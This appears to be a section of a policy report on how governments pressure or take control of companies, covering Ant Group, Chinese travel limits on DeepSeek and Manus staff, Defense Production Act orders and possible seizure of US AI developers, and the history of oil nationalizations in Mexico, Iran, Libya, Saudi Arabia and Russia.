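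A government can put effective pressure on a company during a share sale because the company has promised investors a date and a price. The best-known example is China's treatment of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled. Regulators approved Ant's share sale on October 21, 2020. Three days later, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai that criticized financial regulation and accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality. Four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on November 2. The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record.

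Regulators had reason for concern, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, so banks bore most of the risk. Draft rules published on November 2 would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of each joint loan. Investors who had bought at the planned price would have owned a much less profitable business. But regulators knew how Ant made its money when they approved the share sale in October. Internal documents showing when the rules were drafted and when officials decided to suspend the sale would indicate how much the speech mattered. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale.

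Ma largely disappeared from public view for almost three months. Ant restructured its business under closer supervision, and in January 2023 it announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 percent. Regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan that July. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs, which suggests the government had stopped treating him as an opponent.

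### Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff

Chinese AI researchers face the strictest reported limits on movement. According to NDTV, The Information reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding key employees' passports to stop them leaving China without approval. The Information also reported that the government was directly involved in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the state or DeepSeek's managers had imposed the travel limits.

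The limits later spread to other companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Its sources were unnamed, and Reuters could not immediately verify the claim (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). By late September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval even for short holidays, and officials expected to add more names to the list, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

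A regulation that took effect on September 15 gives the government a published legal power to stop some of these people from leaving the country. Article 4 covers citizens who break rules on exporting or importing technology in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, stresses that the article requires both a violation and a possible security risk, and that the United States and Australia can also refuse passports on security grounds. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘No problem at all’* (2026) thought the regulation mostly formalized existing practice but also widened the authorities' powers.

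Article 4 does not clearly authorize the practice Bloomberg described. The regulation applies to people who have broken a rule, while the reported approval system covers people who have not been accused of anything, and even their children.

Travel restrictions on AI staff may have an innocent explanation, since states often supervise the travel of people who know important secrets. China already did so for nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, and Americans with security clearances must report foreign trips. DeepSeek may also want to stop rivals from hiring its researchers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers sometimes present the surrender of passports as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. A written official instruction, or a case in which officials refused a trip that the employer had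 approved, would help to show whether the company or the government is responsible.

### Exit bans on the founders of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and is not a frontier developer. It moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced it was buying the company for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026).

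On April 27 the agency's investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Tencent and other investors then bought Manus back from Meta, and in October the company raised more than $500 million. By then the authorities had lifted the limits on both founders, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that the regulators had achieved their aim and that mainly Chinese investors now controlled the company. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, where it had more than a hundred employees in December.

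Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely bars anyone who may be under investigation from leaving the country, and a regulator has an obvious interest in keeping witnesses available. The date officials lifted the ban would help show its purpose, but it is not public. The ban served the inquiry if it ended once the founders had finished answering questions, but if they had to wait until Meta had given up its shares, the government was using the ban to get the sale reversed.

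### Detention

Arrest is the most severe form of pressure, and it can begin as ordinary law enforcement. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the United States' request. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later President Trump told Reuters he would intervene in the case if it would help reach a trade deal with China.

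Prosecutors had evidence for their accusation, and Meng accepted a statement of facts in 2021 under an agreement that let her go home. But Trump's remark gave China reason to see her as a hostage in the trade talks, whatever the prosecutors intended. Russia used arrests against a domestic company, the oil producer Yukos, jailing its leaders before taking over its main assets. Neither the American disputes with AI developers in 2026 nor the Manus case led to a reported arrest.

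### Telling pressure from ordinary enforcement

An action is more likely to be pressure rather than enforcement if it closely follows a dispute, if it singles out one company, or if officials drop it in return for a concession.

| Case | What came before | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan at Intel | A senator's questions about China | One executive | A government stake, and Tan stayed |
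| Anthropic's foreign staff | A dispute over a safeguard bypass | One company | A new classifier and commitments to the government |
| Huang at Nvidia | Revelations about an affair | One executive | Reinstatement after official input |
| FTC investigation | Safety incidents | Several companies | Still open |
| Ant Group | Ma's critical speech | One company at first | Restructuring, a fine and Ma's loss of control |
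| DeepSeek's staff | No known dispute | Staff at several companies | No reported end |
| Manus's founders | The sale to Meta | Two founders | Reversal of the sale |

Regulators settle cases all the time, so an offer to drop one is suspicious mainly when the concession would not repair the alleged wrong. Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus repaired the violation that Chinese officials said they were investigating, so that case resembles enforcement by harsh means. The US government's stake in Intel did nothing about Tan's Chinese investments, so Intel is the clearer example of pressure, even though Tan kept his job and his freedom.

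These features are more useful for detecting retaliation than for detecting a loss of control. China's travel limits affect several companies and did not follow a known dispute with any of them, so they look more like policy than punishment. Yet if the reports are accurate, the limits have already given the state a say over developers' staff for much longer than the June export order did.

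## Compelled supply and public ownership

An American president can try to order a frontier developer to supply its model, or try to bring the company into public ownership. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, may already permit some supply orders. A takeover would need money and almost certainly a vote in Congress. Both measures go further than pressure on executives and staff, but they require preparation, much of which would be public.

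### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Its main power to compel is in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides this title into priority orders and a broader power of allocation. A priority order requires a company to serve the government before other customers. A developer short of computing power would have to run the Pentagon's requests first, but it would supply everyone with the same product. The government regularly issues such orders, including for software.

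The allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Title I also lets him make a company accept a contract. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

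In October 2023, President Biden used Title VII, a milder part of the Defense Production Act, to require AI companies to report on their training of powerful models, the results of safety tests and the models' weights. His executive order gave officials information but no decision-making power, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The precedent would still make it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all.

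A president could also easily call a frontier model essential to national defence. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have kept stretching that term to subsidize favoured industries. Trump applied the term to natural gas in April 2026, and by October officials were putting Defense Production Act money into a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

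Most of these powers are temporary. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that they lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of the stopgap spending law that Trump signed in September, extends them to December 11, 2026.

A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and narrow it. The president could use the act's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The limit might not restrain a determined president, since presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in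 force. But it would require him to take a public step before sending a company an order.

### The dispute over retraining a model

The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but within days the administration had apparently chosen the supply-chain designation instead, according to Lawfare. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger to military systems.

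No order followed, so no court has ruled on what the Pentagon could have demanded. It might have asked for the existing Claude without Anthropic's contract terms, or told Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

If the Pentagon wanted only the contract terms removed, it would argue that it was ordering the same model with the same weights. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the product, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department regulations help Anthropic by letting a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

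An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies have claimed that the act can force companies to accept orders for things they do not normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended this. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague statutes, and it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

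The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give it. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes compulsion, while the FBI relied on a general law about court orders. But the Pentagon would face a free-speech objection that the courts have not settled. If a developer's training choices are like an editor's, an order to change them would force the company to express values it rejects.

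An order about contract terms could soon lead to one about training. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes the Pentagon winning access to Claude on its own terms and then finding that the model still refuses some work. Officials would then have to specify the behaviour they wanted, which is difficult when engineers cannot fully predict what training will produce. Anthropic's position has a weakness too, because it had already made a special version of Claude for the Pentagon and could hardly claim that it never adapts a model for the military.

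The government may not need to win this argument in court. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through consultation, though Anthropic refused in February despite the threat. A signed order would be harder to defy because of the criminal penalty, and Bullock expected that a company would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Unlike a plain priority order, an order that removed the usage limits would transfer the right to decide permitted uses to the government for as long as the order lasted.

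### Seizure and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised Truman's order. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

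Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which places presidential actions in three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and he must rely on the Constitution alone.

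Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, and the seizure of an AI developer would probably belong there too. The original DPA let the president requisition property. Truman's lawyers had dismissed that power as too slow for the steel crisis, and Congress let it expire in 1953. A president today would therefore have less support from the act than Truman had.

A president might turn to the Military Selective Service Act, which still lets him take possession of a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision with physical goods in mind. A data centre might count as a facility, but a court would probably not extend the provision to a whole company and its research.

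Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally award the market value of what the owner lost. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a temporary wartime seizure in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), and held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be protected property. The government might therefore still owe compensation if it took only a copy of a model's weights. But owners can sue for compensation afterward, so the cost need not delay a seizure that Congress has authorized.

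### What a purchase would cost

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a 5 percent stake in Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion in July, which implies that the whole company was worth $965 billion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost about $1.8 trillion. The Pentagon's entire Defense Production Act budget request for 2027, about $30.4 billion, would buy less than 4 percent of either company.

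These prices come from private investment and may have changed since. Both companies were preparing to list their shares, which would give the government a public price to negotiate over, and official threats could lower that price. Google DeepMind has no price of its own because it is part of Alphabet, so a government that wanted it would have to buy Alphabet or separate the two.

### Which rights come with a stake

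The August 2025 Intel deal, which followed Trump's call for the company's chief executive to resign, gave the government very little say in the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for about a tenth of Intel, at $20.47 a share, using money Intel was already due to receive under federal chip programmes. It got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business, which discourages Intel from selling its factories.

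A single share can give a government a veto over some of a company's major decisions. In June 2025 the administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in return for a golden share, which requires the president's consent before U.S. Steel moves its headquarters, shifts production abroad or closes certain plants. The government paid nothing for the share because it had the power to block the sale. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration has already used the share to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

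China has used golden shares, officially called special management shares, in its internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State-linked investors took similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. Managers have good reason to listen to a state-appointed director, even one who can be outvoted, because they also depend on the state for licences.

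In the United States, public stakes in AI developers were still only a proposal in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI first took the idea to the White House more than a year before July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan, a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) describes both efforts. Trump told reporters on June 5 that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes under discussion in the industry at 1 to 5 percent.

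In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a plan for each leading developer to put 5 percent of its equity into a government fund. The fund might resemble Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents an annual dividend. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) notes that a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, no other developer had indicated that it would take part. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical blog post dated October 7, still described the fund as an idea in circulation.

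| Holding | Size | Main rights | What the government could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10% | Votes, mostly cast with the board | Very little |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Veto over closures and relocation | Whether certain plants stay open |
| ByteDance subsidiary | 1% | One of three directors | Nothing alone, but it has a voice on the board |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | Not settled | Nothing, if the fund is passive |
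| Sanders's bill | 50% of voting shares | Half the votes | Potentially who runs the company |

The public stake that OpenAI proposed would not subordinate the company as long as it was passive. The idea is much older than the dispute over GPT-5.6, although the timing looks suspicious because the report appeared days after officials had limited that model's launch. The fund's rules would show whether it was meant to share wealth, through a right to dividends that left OpenAI's decisions alone, or to gain control, for example through a veto over releases.

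Even a passive stake could affect how officials use their other powers. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. It might approve a risky model to protect the value of its shares, or treat a rival in which it holds no stake more harshly. The R Street Institute fears that officials would use stakes to influence what models say. Supporters reply that the public should share in the gains from AI, but a tax or a fund without voting rights could also achieve this.

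### The draft bill that mentions nationalization

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill contains the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used very similar wording in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and have it develop options for government oversight, such as nationalization. The bill would not authorize anyone to take over a company.

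Blackburn's text was still a draft when The Cairo Review discussed it in June 2026, and Congress has not enacted it. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of a plan. It would be much stronger evidence in a bill that named an agency to run a developer, funded compensation and had the support of committee leaders.

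### How likely a formal takeover is

Triolo, in The Cairo Review, lists unresolved questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust in a takeover, and points out that the developers are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. He expects them to become more like defence contractors, which remain in private hands. A government that can already influence releases and choose early customers also has less reason to pay for the whole company.

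A takeover could also destroy what the government wanted. In jhallard's scenario, a forced retraining drives out a few senior researchers, projects slow down, investors begin to account for political risk, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind. The scenario is plausible but speculative, and it may exaggerate how fragile these companies are. Anthropic kept growing during its fight with the Pentagon, though it had a court's protection.

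A crisis could remove several of these obstacles at once, because Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It authorized the takeover of the telephone network during the First World War. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it took about ten weeks to pass a law moving airport screening from private contractors to a new federal agency. A similar vote on AI would move a seizure from Jackson's weakest category of presidential power to his strongest, and the only remaining obstacle would be the duty to pay.

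A financial crisis could make the price of public ownership manageable. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered the failing insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government received a stake of nearly 80 percent and replaced the chief executive. An AI developer with huge computing bills could need a similar rescue if investors lost confidence. jhallard imagines the government guaranteeing those bills in return for board seats and more classified work. The company would accept those terms only because the alternative was bankruptcy.

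Seizure of a healthy developer without a vote in Congress is the least likely of these outcomes. A small stake with special rights is more plausible, because it costs little and the administration has already obtained one at U.S. Steel. The government would probably obtain such a stake when the company needed something from it, such as a rescue or approval of a foreign investment.

### Preparations that outsiders could see

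- **Emergency declarations.** A president who declares a national emergency must publish the declaration and specify which legal powers he intends to use. Most declarations concern sanctions, so a new one matters only if it covers AI models, chips or data centres, or invokes powers over domestic companies.
- **Appropriations.** A purchase would need far more money than the DPA fund holds, since the fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money from year to year. A request for tens of billions of dollars to buy shares in AI companies would be a strong sign. A request for chips or electricity would not, because the government needs both for its own systems.
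- **Draft orders.** Officials write many contingency plans that nobody uses, so a leaked draft proves little by itself. It deserves more attention if it cites a specific statute, names the official who would take charge and explains how the government would pay the owners.
- **Asset inventories.** The government regularly surveys industries to find shortages, and the DPA lets it demand answers. Questions about how many chips a developer owns fit that purpose. Questions about where it stores its weights could be about security, but questions about which employees could run its systems without the current managers would be hard to explain except as preparation for a takeover.
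- **Government observers on boards.** An observer can attend meetings but cannot vote. Lenders often ask for one to protect their money, so the warning sign is an observer at a company that owes the government nothing, or one who can delay a decision.

Congress's next decision on the DPA will be an early sign. If it renews the act with the House bill's limits, a president will need a declared emergency to send a developer a priority order. If it renews the act unchanged, he can send one without public warning, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company objects.

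## Oil: what came before the takeovers

No government has yet taken over a frontier AI developer, so evidence about how such takeovers begin has to come from other industries. Oil has one of the longest records. Governments on several continents seized or bought out private oil companies during the twentieth century, and economists have counted these takeovers. In the best-known cases, the government usually began with a financial demand and took the property only after months or years of dispute.

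### Mexico, 1936 to 1938

In November 1936 a new national union of oil workers demanded a single contract from the foreign companies in Mexico, the largest of which belonged to Royal Dutch Shell. That month, Congress passed a law that let the president expropriate private property for public benefit. The companies rejected the union's terms, and the workers went on strike in May 1937. In December a federal labour board ordered the companies to raise wages and benefits by about 26 million pesos a year.

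The companies said they could not afford this and appealed, but the Supreme Court ruled against them on March 1, 1938. In the last days before the expropriation, they offered to pay the full sum but still objected to clauses that reduced managers' control over staff. President Lázaro Cárdenas announced the expropriation on March 18, sixteen months after the union's demand. He may not have planned to take over the industry when the dispute began. But once the companies refused to carry out a Supreme Court ruling, he could hardly back down without conceding that foreign companies were above Mexican law.

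### Iran, 1947 to 1954

Iran's quarrel with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, was mainly about how to divide the profits. An early move came in October 1947, when parliament passed a law requiring officials to be present when the company made decisions affecting Iran's royalties (Mahdavi, 2014, *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*). In 1949 the company offered a modest increase but not an equal split. An opposition deputy complained that Iran would get seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela received about thirty. Parliament rejected the agreement, and Britain told Iran to take it or leave it.

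Parliament rejected the agreement again in 1951. By several accounts the company had by then accepted the principle of equal shares, but the prime minister, Ali Razmara, had not made this public. Razmara opposed nationalization, and an extremist group assassinated him on March 7. Within two weeks parliament passed a nationalization bill championed by Mohammad Mossadegh, who soon became prime minister.

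After taking the oil fields, Iran could not sell much oil because the large Western companies controlled most of the tankers and buyers, and the British navy enforced an embargo. American and British intelligence agencies helped overthrow Mossadegh in August 1953. From 1954 a consortium of Western companies ran the industry, although Iran remained its formal owner.

### Libya, 1970 to 1973

Muammar Gaddafi's government, which took power in a coup in September 1969, told the oil companies in January 1970 to pay more for each barrel. The larger companies offered only a few cents. The government then concentrated on Occidental, an American company with no other large source of oil outside the United States, and ordered it to cut production by more than a third. Occidental asked Exxon for cheap replacement oil, and Exxon refused. In September Occidental accepted a price rise of 30 cents a barrel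 and a higher tax rate, and the other companies accepted similar terms within weeks.

In January 1971 the companies secretly agreed to share oil with any member that Libya cut off. That promise might have saved Occidental the previous summer, but by January its settlement had already set the terms for everyone. Libya nationalized BP's share of a large field in December 1971, and in August 1973 Occidental gave up 51 percent of its Libyan business. The government had been deciding how much oil Occidental could produce since the spring of 1970, so anyone watching only for changes of ownership would have noticed the company's loss of control more than three years late.

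### Saudi Arabia, 1968 to 1980

Saudi Arabia acquired Aramco from four American oil companies without seizing it. In 1968 OPEC, the association of oil-exporting countries, declared that its members could claim part ownership of companies operating on their territory. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, presented this "participation" as an alternative to nationalization. The American companies resisted until 1972, when they agreed to sell the state 25 percent from January 1973 and a majority about ten years later.

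The timetable lasted one year. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973, and in 1974 the state raised its share to 60 percent. It completed the purchase in 1980. The signed schedule gave the American companies little protection once the asset became far more valuable, but they stayed in the business because they continued to supply engineers and managers and to buy much of the oil.

Iran after 1954 and Saudi Arabia after 1974 each owned their oil industry, but foreigners still largely ran it. In his later work, Mahdavi distinguishes nationalizing ownership from nationalizing operations. A Texas National Security Review roundtable on that work explains that control of operations gives a state more authority over how fast companies extract its oil.

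### Yukos, 2003 to 2007

Yukos was a private Russian oil company, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man. He financed opposition parties and was discussing the sale of a large stake to an American oil company. The authorities arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky in October. In December the tax ministry presented Yukos with a claim for more than $3 billion, and further claims brought the total to well over $20 billion within a year.

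Yukos offered to pay in instalments and to hand over shares, but the government refused. A court order also barred the company from selling assets to raise the money. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and in 2007 Rosneft acquired most of its remaining assets.

The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that much of the tax assessment against Yukos had a legal basis, but that Russia had enforced it disproportionately and had given the company too little time to prepare its defence. An observer in December 2003 could reasonably have seen an ordinary, if aggressive, tax dispute. The government's refusal to accept payment was a much better sign of what it wanted, because a tax collector would normally rather collect the money than bankrupt the taxpayer.

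| Case | Time from first public move to loss of control | Compensation | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16 months | About $24 million plus interest for most US companies (1942) and $81 million plus interest for Shell's company (1947) | Fell by nearly a fifth in the first year |
| Iran | 41 months | £25 million from Iran, and much more from the companies that joined the consortium | Exports almost stopped until 1954 |
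| Libya (Occidental) | 43 months | About $136 million for 51 percent | National output fell by more than half from 1970 to 1975, partly on government orders |
| Saudi Arabia | About 72 months to a state majority | Negotiated payments, roughly at book value | Rose from under 8 million to about 10 million barrels a day from 1973 to 1980 |
| Yukos | 17 months to the sale of its main unit | None paid by Russia, despite arbitration awards of $50 billion | Held roughly steady at the main unit, while growth in Russian output slowed |

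The two fastest takeovers went through courts and official tribunals. A wage award or a tax bill gave the government a deadline, and a company that missed it appeared to be breaking the law. In Mexico and Iran, the companies accepted the main financial demand only after politicians had committed to more. An earlier concession might have prevented the takeover in either country, but the Libyan companies conceded within a year and still lost their majority stakes three years later.

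### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon proposed an explanation for such disputes that became known as the obsolescing bargain. As Andersson (1989) summarizes it in *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*, poor countries gain bargaining power as they develop and as companies invest money that they cannot recover by leaving.

Before anyone drills, the company has the stronger bargaining position. It has the capital and the engineers, it bears the risk of finding nothing, and it can choose another country, so the government offers generous terms. If the company finds oil, that risk disappears, and its money is now in wells and pipelines that it cannot move. Local engineers learn to run them. The original terms now look like a bad deal for the country, and the company can no longer credibly threaten to leave.

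Libya is the best fit among the five cases. The companies had built a large industry there in about a decade, and the government turned on them while that industry was doing well. But Gaddafi was also lucky. The Suez Canal was closed and a major pipeline through Syria broke down in May 1970, so Europe badly needed oil from a nearby country. Without that need, the companies' sunk investment would have given him less power.

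The Saudi case suggests a refinement of Vernon's theory, that a state takes over each part of the business when it no longer needs the company for that part. Saudi Arabia could afford the shares years before it could replace the engineers. In 1951, Iran's government misjudged how much it still needed the company. The company could not recover its investment in the wells and the huge refinery, as Vernon's theory requires, but it also controlled shipping and access to customers, which Iran could not seize.

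The theory explains less about Mexico. Output there had peaked in 1921 and the companies had been shifting investment to Venezuela, so the government was not seizing a new success. The theory fits Yukos worst, because Khodorkovsky's group had bought existing Soviet oil fields cheaply in the 1990s and taken little exploration risk. His political ambitions and the possible sale to Americans explain the timing of the takeover better than the age of the investment does.

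### Counting takeovers

A handful of cases cannot show how often takeovers happen. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard count of takeovers in developing countries, covering all industries from 1960 to 1979. He counted a forced sale or a forced change of contract as a takeover if it made a foreign owner give up its business. His unit was the "act", which covers any number of firms in one industry, country and year (quoted in Kennedy 1992, in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*). The seizure of a giant copper company counts as one act, and so does the seizure of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka.

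*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) extended Kobrin's data and studied oil alone from 1960 to 2006. Mahdavi instead recorded the year in which each of 62 oil-producing countries first set up a majority state-owned oil company.

| Data | What counts as one takeover | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Kobrin's count, extended to 1985 by Kennedy | Forced divestment of foreign firms in one industry, country and year | 598 acts in 79 developing countries, or about 0.29 per country per year |
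| Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, as summarized on VoxEU | Expropriation of a foreign-owned oil producer | 73 from 1960 to 2002, or 1.7 per year worldwide |
| Mahdavi | A new majority state-owned oil company | 39 after 1944, or about 3 percent per country per year |

The last rate is Mahdavi's 39 takeovers divided by the 1,260 country-years in his main analysis, which leaves out countries that have already nationalized. Kobrin's data give a similar order of magnitude for oil. Petroleum accounts for about 18 percent of expropriation acts in a longer series covering 1922 to 2006, and 18 percent of 0.29 is about 0.05 acts per country per year. None of these counts gives a rate per company, because a single act may cover one firm or hundreds.

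Both averages hide a lot of clustering. More than half of all recorded expropriations took place between 1970 and 1976 (Çakır Melek, 2014, *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”*). Kennedy found that 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries carried out 62 percent of the acts. Most of the 28 had come to power through a coup, a revolution or an anti-colonial war. In his view, they were rejecting dependence on foreigners, not simply exploiting a stronger bargaining position. If he is right, a violent change of government is a better warning than the age of a company's investment.

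Mahdavi's measure also has a weakness, because founding a state oil company does not always mean taking anything from a private one. He notes that the Ugandan company he counts for 2012 had almost no role in production. His 3 percent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of hostile takeovers. But his count leaves out later seizures in countries that already had a state company, and Kobrin's leaves out domestic owners, so neither would include the destruction of Yukos.

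### What raises the risk

Guriev and colleagues found more takeovers when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The price effect needs explaining, because a government that wants more money from expensive oil could simply raise taxes and let the more efficient private company keep running the fields. They argue on VoxEU that a government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so a company relies on the government's interest in future revenue. When prices are very high, the immediate gain can outweigh that interest. The pattern held within individual countries as their institutions weakened or strengthened.

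Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, find another reason in the contracts themselves. They examined 2,468 agreements in 38 countries and found that tax payments generally rose linearly with the oil price. Companies therefore kept roughly the same share of each extra dollar, and the total profit available to seize grew as the price rose. They also argue that companies cannot tell how much a seizure would hurt a particular government. A company may knowingly accept some risk of losing everything in return for better terms in most years.

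They criticized the earlier sample for including countries that produced no oil, where there was nothing to seize. Using only producing countries, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the oil price raised the yearly chance of a takeover by 0.84 percentage points, and that an equal increase in past production, their measure of local expertise, raised it by 0.79 points. Both effects are large compared with an average risk of a few percent, and the second supports Vernon's theory. However, Mahdavi found no clear effect from a similar measure, the number of years a country had been producing oil.

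Mahdavi's estimates for single factors are also easy to read as yearly probabilities:

- An oil price three standard deviations above its trend raises the risk from about 1 percent to 4 percent.
- Membership of OPEC, his rough marker for resentment over revenue, raises it from 1 percent to just under 5 percent.
- A move from full autocracy to full democracy lowers it from about 3 percent to less than 1 percent.

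Takeovers in other countries during the previous year also seem to raise the risk, although the statistical uncertainty is just wide enough to include no effect. One possible reason is that each unpunished takeover makes retaliation against the next one less likely. Mahdavi argues in an article for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, that leaders also nationalize when they see others getting better deals. The Iranian deputy who compared royalties in 1949 was making the same complaint about other countries' deals.

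The model is better at ranking years by the risk of nationalization than at predicting individual takeovers. In 1974, after the oil price shock, the estimated probability of nationalization in Qatar rose from 35 to 62 percent. For most countries that did nationalize, the estimate peaked at only 20 to 30 percent. The estimate for Iran was low in 1951, the year of its takeover, because oil prices were low and Iran's government faced more checks than most autocracies. The estimate for the United States reached 10 percent in 1974, and no takeover followed.

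### Disputes that ended without a takeover

The five cases at the start of this section are famous because the companies lost. They show how takeovers begin, but other disputes began the same way and ended in higher taxes or shared ownership.

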